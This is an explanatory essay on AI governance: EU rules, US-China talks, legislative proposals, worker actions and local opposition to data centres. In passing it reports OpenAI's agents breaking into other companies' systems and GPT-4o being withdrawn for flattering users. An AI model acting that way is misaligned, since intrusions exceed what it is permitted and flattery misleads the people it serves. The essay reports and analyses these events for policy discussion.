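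Europe's disclosure rules had an effect before anyone could enforce them. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed a code of practice that spells out how to comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. The code covers risk assessment, security and incident reports, so the companies that signed it accepted more scrutiny of their releases. Signing does not show that any of them delayed a release because of the code.

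The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that even one company going back on its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. More than two weeks before the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, so the accord did not cause those promises. Its effect will be easier to see at Meta and xAI, which had promised less.

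### Support for displaced workers

Help for people who lose their jobs is unlikely to change what a developer builds, but it could change who gains from AI. Governments can set it up without predicting which jobs will disappear. Amodei's June essay proposes better statistics on job losses, training grants, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost income when people have to take a lower-paid job.

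A worker who goes from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would get $10,000 a year from a scheme that covered half the loss. The United States has tried this for workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign trade. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and that the scheme roughly paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. It was part of a wider programme that stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, after Congress let the programme lapse.

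Wage insurance works only if there are other jobs to take. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, Amodei would consider a universal basic income or giving every citizen a stake in the economy through a capital account. He would pay for basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains taxes, and he expects fast growth to make it affordable. He may be right about the money, but if Keller is right that governments treat people well partly because they depend on people's work, it would be safer to establish a right to income or capital while that dependence lasts.

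### Agreements between states

Any of these measures could fail if developers in another country ignored them, and American officials worry most about China. At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites a researcher's example of AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. The other government would need a quick way to say it had not ordered an attack. The article also quotes an investor who asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

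The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. This seems to go further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither account explains how one army could check whether a person had approved another army's drone strike.

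Neither leader appears to have agreed to slow AI development. The *Global Times* had dismissed Amodei's plan as a way of holding China back, and the chip rule of 16 November gave Beijing further reason to think so. Yet Chinese officials seem to want talks about AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI that would emphasise spreading the technology to poorer countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing promised greater cooperation on AI after the Shenzhen meeting. A deal on AI incidents or on keeping instructions for biological weapons out of chatbots therefore looks much more likely than a joint limit on the pace of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls any arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

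Glenn would rather work through the United Nations. In his Club of Rome article he asks for a session of the General Assembly devoted to AGI, which would discuss four proposals:

- an observatory that tracks progress towards AGI and gives early warnings
- an international system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy
- a framework convention with shared objectives and flexible protocols
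- a study of whether the UN should have an AGI agency

The observatory could start soonest, because governments give up nothing by receiving warnings. The General Assembly took a step toward this in August 2025, when it decided to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments. A framework convention begins with broad principles and leaves the hard limits for later protocols. This can work quickly. Governments signed a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed to limits on CFCs in 1987. But they signed a climate convention in 1992, and the first binding limits on emissions came into force only in 2005. Glenn expects AI to surpass human intelligence within five to ten years, and on that timeline the pace of the climate negotiations would be too slow. He hopes shared fear will speed up negotiations on AI, as it led to agreements on managing nuclear weapons during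 the Cold War. But the first attempt to control those weapons failed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima.

### What inspectors would have to see

A treaty that limited AI training would need inspectors who could detect a secret training run without stealing the other side's models. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a coded record of the model it was training, and developers would keep a log of their training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the log.

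The sample could be quite small. If a country has a million chips and uses 1% of them for a forbidden run, the chance that n randomly chosen chips include at least one of these is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to 95% with only 300 chips. But the calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips. They could not sample a data centre they did not know about, so they would also need sales records from manufacturers, satellite images and figures on electricity use. Chips made secretly at home would be the hardest to find, and export controls give China more reason to make its own.

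A rule about how companies use finished models would be even harder to verify. From outside, a model that designs its successor looks much like one that writes software for customers, since both run on the same chips. Inspectors would have to read internal records, as METR's staff can at Anthropic, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States letting the other's officials do that. They might accept neutral inspectors or automatic monitoring that reports only violations, but somebody would have to develop and test such systems first. That research would be worth funding now, even though neither government wants a treaty yet.

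### Three proposals for Washington

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation.

1. Developers assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as those of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed assessors test the most capable models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
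4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government can stop training or release if a model's capabilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not kept up.

The best argument for this plan is that it covers what happens inside AI companies, where the acceleration is taking place. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to test the new model and stay involved in the research. A regulator could lengthen it considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*.

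The wait would matter more as AI research got faster. Suppose each model builds its successor. If that took 60 days, a 60-day wait would cut the number of generations a year from six to three. If it took ten days, the same wait would cut the number from 36 to five. However fast research became, the wait would allow no more than about six generations a year. These figures overstate the effect, because the previous model would stay in use, as it does during Anthropic's own 14-day wait. A company might also avoid the wait by dividing a large improvement into steps so small that no single model counts as significantly more capable than the last.

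Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He complained, Common Dreams reports, that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says that passing his principles will be one of his top priorities and that states should be largely free to adopt stronger protections. Bullock says an easy test would be to write the bill that the essay describes and ask whether Anthropic supports it.

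Sanders and Casar introduced a much stricter bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had established rules and a review process. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government could dissolve companies that broke the law and imprison individuals for up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

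Two of Amodei's critics at the AI Futures Project make what may be the best argument for a ban, that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. If they are right, approving models one at a time will eventually let through one that nobody can control, so it is safer to stop beforehand. The sponsors also want international agreements and export controls, so that the ban would not apply only to Americans.

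It is difficult to decide which systems a ban should cover. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. That covers AGI under most definitions, and OpenAI already claims that GPT-6 Astra probably marks the onset of AGI. The Act might therefore ban a product that people were already using when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. The definition also covers systems capable of disempowering humanity, but applying that part would require the kind of test that supporters of a ban say does not exist.

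Trump's argument that strict rules would help China is strongest if China would not slow down in return. American companies would then lose part of their lead, and the first country to build very powerful AI might be one whose rules Americans cannot influence. Bessent adds that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. A government can also deal with particular dangers as they appear without passing a broad law, as the Commerce Department did in June.

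But that order shows that Trump's administration was willing to stop a leading American model when it thought the danger was serious enough. Bessent's view that China is probably many years behind in chips also supports Amodei's answer that the American lead leaves room for caution. The disagreement with Amodei is partly about how long the lead is and how well export controls can protect it. It is also about whether being first would help a winner that could not control what it had built, and Sanders and Casar think it would not.

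### How long a law takes

The EU's AI Act shows what can happen to a technology while lawmakers negotiate.

| Date | Progress of the act | OpenAI's leading general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes it, with no rules for general-purpose models | GPT-3 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and national governments agree on a text that includes such rules | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | It enters into force | GPT-4o |
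| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | GPT-5 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | GPT-5.6 |

The process took more than five years, and some of the act still does not apply. The rules on high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire or who gets a loan, were due to start in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready, and most of these rules will now begin in December 2027 or August 2028. The slow pace did give the EU time to add provisions on the models that now cause the most concern, which the original proposal did not mention.

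Other governments have moved faster. California's SB 53 came into force less than a year after its introduction in January 2025, although the governor had vetoed a tougher bill the year before. Commerce issued its order against Anthropic without needing a new law. How long a government takes depends heavily on how many people must agree, so legislators can save time by giving an agency powers in advance and letting it adjust the details. Amodei's waiting period would work this way if a regulator could extend it without returning to Congress.

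ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to fast-track existing AI oversight bills. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) suggests could make a law more likely. But Trump can veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Without his agreement or many Republican votes, a federal law might have to wait until his term ends in January 2029. A developer that finished training a frontier model every month or two would produce another 12 to 24 in the two years from January 2027.

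## What influence do workers, local communities and the public have?

People outside governments and boardrooms influence AI mainly by withholding something that companies need, such as their work, land and electricity, votes, purchases or approval. A screenwriter can refuse to work tomorrow, and a town council can reject a data centre at its next meeting, while a federal law on AI may have to wait for a new president. How much people can get in return depends largely on whether companies can find what they need elsewhere.

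### Hollywood's writers

The Luddites fought over the terms on which employers brought in machines, and lost. Hollywood's screenwriters had a similar dispute in 2023 and won much of it. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on 2 May and reached a tentative deal with the studios on 24 September, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The issues included AI and pay from streaming.

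The most important term concerns pay. Studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing one, so they could have had AI produce a bad first draft and paid a writer the lower rate to fix it. WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that under the agreement, AI output does not count as literary material, and a writer who receives an AI-generated screenplay gets the pay and status of its first writer. Fortune (2023) reported that studios must also tell writers when they hand over AI-generated material. Studios cannot require a writer to use AI, according to LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, though a writer may choose to if the studio agrees. The union did not win a ban on training AI with its members' scripts. It only reserved the right to argue that such training is illegal.

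These terms have lasted so far. In April 2026 the two sides agreed on a new contract after only weeks of negotiation, and the WGA (2026) announced that 90% of those voting had approved it. According to the WGA's summary, the contract keeps every AI protection from 2023. Companies must now also notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but the contract does not guarantee any.

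The contract protects a writer's pay and credit on a given job, but it does not require studios to keep making as many shows. When members approved the deal, the union's president said the industry was shrinking. AI is probably not the main cause, since studios were already cutting back after years of heavy spending on streaming.

The strike also took place when no AI could write a usable screenplay, so the studios could not replace the writers. The new contract runs until May 2030. If AI can write popular shows by then, another strike will cost the studios much less. A new company that makes films with AI would not have to follow the union's contract unless it signed it.

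### Staff inside the AI companies

AI researchers are harder to replace than most workers, and some have tried to use this as leverage. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. By early August the statement had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

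A count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026) suggests that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI operation had signed the letter by the first evening. xAI was notably absent. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers may have been higher.

It is hard to isolate the letter's effect. Amodei published an essay with almost the same title six weeks later. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in had shaken Altman too, and quotes him saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The same incident may therefore have moved the staff and their bosses separately. The request to Washington has had little visible result. The White House accord of September covers internal controls and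 auditors, neither of which is a means of slowing development.

Signing a letter also doesn't deprive an employer of anything. AI staff showed much more power in November 2023, when their threat to leave OpenAI brought Altman back. Many owned shares in the company and were waiting to sell them at a high price. Employees who own part of a frontier developer may worry about the race, but they could lose money if their company drops out of it.

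Resignations have changed less than their publicity might suggest. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. OpenAI broke up his team, and there is no sign that his departure slowed OpenAI down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, resigned from OpenAI that spring and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After journalists reported the terms of such promises, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it would not take their shares. Kokotajlo's refusal made it easier for others to speak, which probably mattered more than the loss of his work.

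Staff have sometimes stopped a particular use of AI, at least for a while. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors continued the work, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

In February 2026 more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The signers accused officials of playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). If the companies are in an assurance game, where each would hold firm if it expected the others to, a letter like this can help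 because people at each company learn from it what their counterparts will support.

Researchers' bargaining power may also shrink as AI does more of their work, so a walkout that would have halted a developer in 2023 might only slow it in a few years.

### Workers on the board

Workers could instead have a formal share in running companies. The best causal evidence comes from *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining. Germany used to require even small stock corporations to let workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In August 1994 a new law exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but most existing ones had to keep their worker directors. Two otherwise similar companies could therefore have different boards for decades because one had incorporated a few weeks before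 the other.

Jäger and his co-authors compared companies incorporated shortly before and shortly after the change. Older companies may differ from younger ones anyway, so the researchers made the same comparison among small limited-liability companies, to which the requirement had never applied, and subtracted any difference they found there.

Jäger and his co-authors found that companies with worker directors had more capital, both in total and per worker. Many economists would have expected these companies to invest less, because owners who fear that workers will claim the profits have less reason to buy machines. The companies also outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled people. They did not pay higher wages than comparable employers, and there was no clear effect on profits. The researchers suggest that regular contact between workers and owners may make it easier to agree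 on investments.

The result is a limited guide to AI because it comes from small companies where workers had only a minority of the seats, in a country where works councils and industry-wide pay agreements are also common. The machines also could not do whole jobs. A worker director might vote for a new lathe but against an AI system that would replace the people who elected her. If worker directors did raise investment at a frontier developer, the company might buy more chips, which would be a drawback for anyone who wants AI to slow down. Worker directors also answer to employees, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm work somewhere else.

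### Land and electricity

Residents near a proposed data centre have some influence over the project because the developer needs a site in their area. Several organisations count the American projects that local opposition has disrupted. Fortune (2026) gives a figure for 2025 from an analyst who tracks the conflicts, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* covers the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the spring. For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a count by the firm Relae, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports one by Heatmap Pro.

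| Period | Source of count | Projects | Planned investment | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Analyst quoted by Fortune | At least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |
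| July–September 2026 | Heatmap Pro | Not given | About $130 billion | Cancelled |

The last two counts cover the same three months but differ by a factor of two, so no single figure is reliable. Heatmap thinks its own is too low, because about 40% of projects do not disclose their cost. But these sums are the full cost of buildings that would have taken years to complete, and a developer who loses one site may build on another, so they do not measure a cut in AI spending. The clearest sign of local power is Heatmap's finding that about half the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. Relae reports that, of the 16 projects it counted, local governments formally refused seven, zoning bans stopped four and developers withdrew five.

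Residents also voted directly on data centres on 3 November, taking the more restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped or endorsed development. A campaign group quoted in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to one.

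The measures are weaker than the score suggests. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that several apply only to large facilities, such as those using more than 25 megawatts, and that state law often protects projects that already have approval. Refusals do not always last either. Fortune reports that Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began within weeks, after the developer sued and the township settled.

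Residents' objections to data centers are mostly about higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. A company can often meet these objections by paying for its own power lines or using less water, without changing its AI models. Local people still get a better deal. Voters in Perry, Ohio, for example, decided that developers seeking certain tax breaks must give the community financial guarantees.

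### The Texas pause

Texas has gone further than any town. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's electricity grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, immediately stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The permit pause ended on 16 November, before the audit finished. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December.

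Even a long pause would stop fewer data centers than the volume of connection requests suggests. Companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts, more than five times Texas's record demand, but some had submitted the same project in several places. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that policy specialists doubted the audits would do much to curb growth.

Some companies can also do without the grid. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that the projects being built in Texas tend to have their own power and a committed customer. Chevron, for instance, is building an off-grid plant to supply Microsoft. The first permit after the freeze apparently went to SpaceX, which owns xAI. A pause therefore most harms developers who cannot afford a private power station. It also makes finished data centres more valuable,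 so local resistance could leave the largest companies with an even bigger share of the industry.

Does all this slow AI or only move it? Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate that 30–50% of the capacity due to open in 2026 could be late, because of shortages of power and trouble with permits as well as opposition. Suppose the shortfall left a developer with 30% less computing power than it had planned. If its computing power normally grows 2.5-fold a year, the delay in years, t, satisfies

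2.5ᵗ = 1/0.7

which gives a little under five months. That is more than three times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. But it is an upper estimate, since the late buildings are only part of a developer's capacity, and a company short of chips would probably ration its customers before it cut its largest training run.

Opposition to data centres would slow AI more if companies had fewer other places to build them. Sanders has called for a national moratorium on new data centres, which would stop companies from avoiding local bans by building in another state. They could still build in the Gulf states or elsewhere abroad, though that would take time and might need American permission to export the chips.

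### Voters and customers

Public opinion has quickly turned against data centres. In August 2026 a poll by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research found that 75% of Americans would oppose one near their home, whereas a year earlier they were about evenly split. The Pew Research Center worded its question differently and got a lower figure. Six in ten respondents said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

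Many Americans are also wary of AI itself. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of Americans said they felt more concerned than excited about its growing use, and only 10% felt more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development.

It is harder to tell how much people care. Capital B cites a poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. People readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, and this question combined two issues. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium on data centres, but Democrats gained ground across most of the country in the same election.

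Abbott's behaviour is better evidence that voters can influence a politician. He ordered the audit three months before the election, while President Trump was saying that communities that rejected data centres would end up "backwards and poor". Permits resumed less than two weeks after Abbott lost, although his office said this was because ERCOT had finished gathering information. According to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, Hinojosa takes office in January and does not think she can stop projects that already have approval.

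Customers can act faster than voters, but they may not want what safety researchers want. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users complained, many because they missed its warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Earlier that year, the company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the update made the model flatter people too much.

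### Deliberation by ordinary people

People often answer poll questions about things they have never had to think through. Organisers of citizens' assemblies try to correct this by choosing people at random, giving them information and letting them discuss a question before they decide. Taiwan held a similar exercise online in March 2024. The digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, then picked about 450 volunteers who roughly matched the population. They met in video groups of about ten, moderated by software, to discuss how to deal with false information and AI-generated fraud. Most wanted the big platforms to take more responsibility for checking advertisers.

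That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to verify who pays for advertisements and disclose the use of deepfakes. A platform that ignores its duties may have to help compensate victims. The officials who organised the assembly credit it with shaping the law. But the government already wanted to act against fraud, so the assembly may have influenced the details more than the decision to legislate.

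In 2023 Anthropic, a frontier developer, tried something comparable with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its commercial Claude 3 models. In both cases the organisers chose the question, and the participants did not get to decide how quickly anyone should build more powerful AI.

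### The Pope's letter

Religious leaders can affect what people regard as acceptable, though they too have no vote on these matters. On 25 May 2026 the Vatican published Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, or formal teaching letter. The full title of *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo called on the world to "disarm" the technology, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the American bishops' conference (USCCB).

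Pope Leo XIV signed the letter on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers' right to form associations and to earn enough to live on. By signing it on that date, he presented AI as a question about labour as well as machines. He had said in 2025 that he took his name mainly because of Leo XIII's letter.

*Rerum Novarum* encouraged Catholic trade unions and later influenced Christian democratic parties, but this took decades. It appeared in 1891, half a century after British wages had begun to rise. The new letter has come much earlier in the transition it addresses, though no government or company has to obey it. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at its launch, so at least one frontier developer wanted to take part in the discussion. But a company can gain respectability from such an invitation without changing its plans.

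### Does the pressure reach the frontier?

A sceptic could accept everything above and still say that these groups influence only where companies use AI and who pays for it. The writers' contract covers scripts and the Taiwanese law covers advertisements, but neither limits which models developers train. A boycott cannot stop a company from using unreleased models to speed up its research, as Anthropic did in 2026.

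One argument for public influence is that AI developers need governments not to interfere and investors to keep funding them, and both pay attention to the public. Abbott, a Republican governor, halted grid approvals that Trump's allies in the industry wanted. Frontier developers also fund much of their training from sales, so losing many customers would eventually reduce their training budgets.

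Workers, local communities and the public do have influence, but so far it has been most effective over buildings and contracts. To affect AI training, they have to act through a legislature, an agency or a board, where their concerns compete with fear of China and industry lobbying. Those concerns may also change in the process. Two neighbours in Ohio may vote against a data centre, one because she wants AI to slow down and the other because he wants a lower electricity bill. A developer can satisfy the second by building its own power station, without slowing training.
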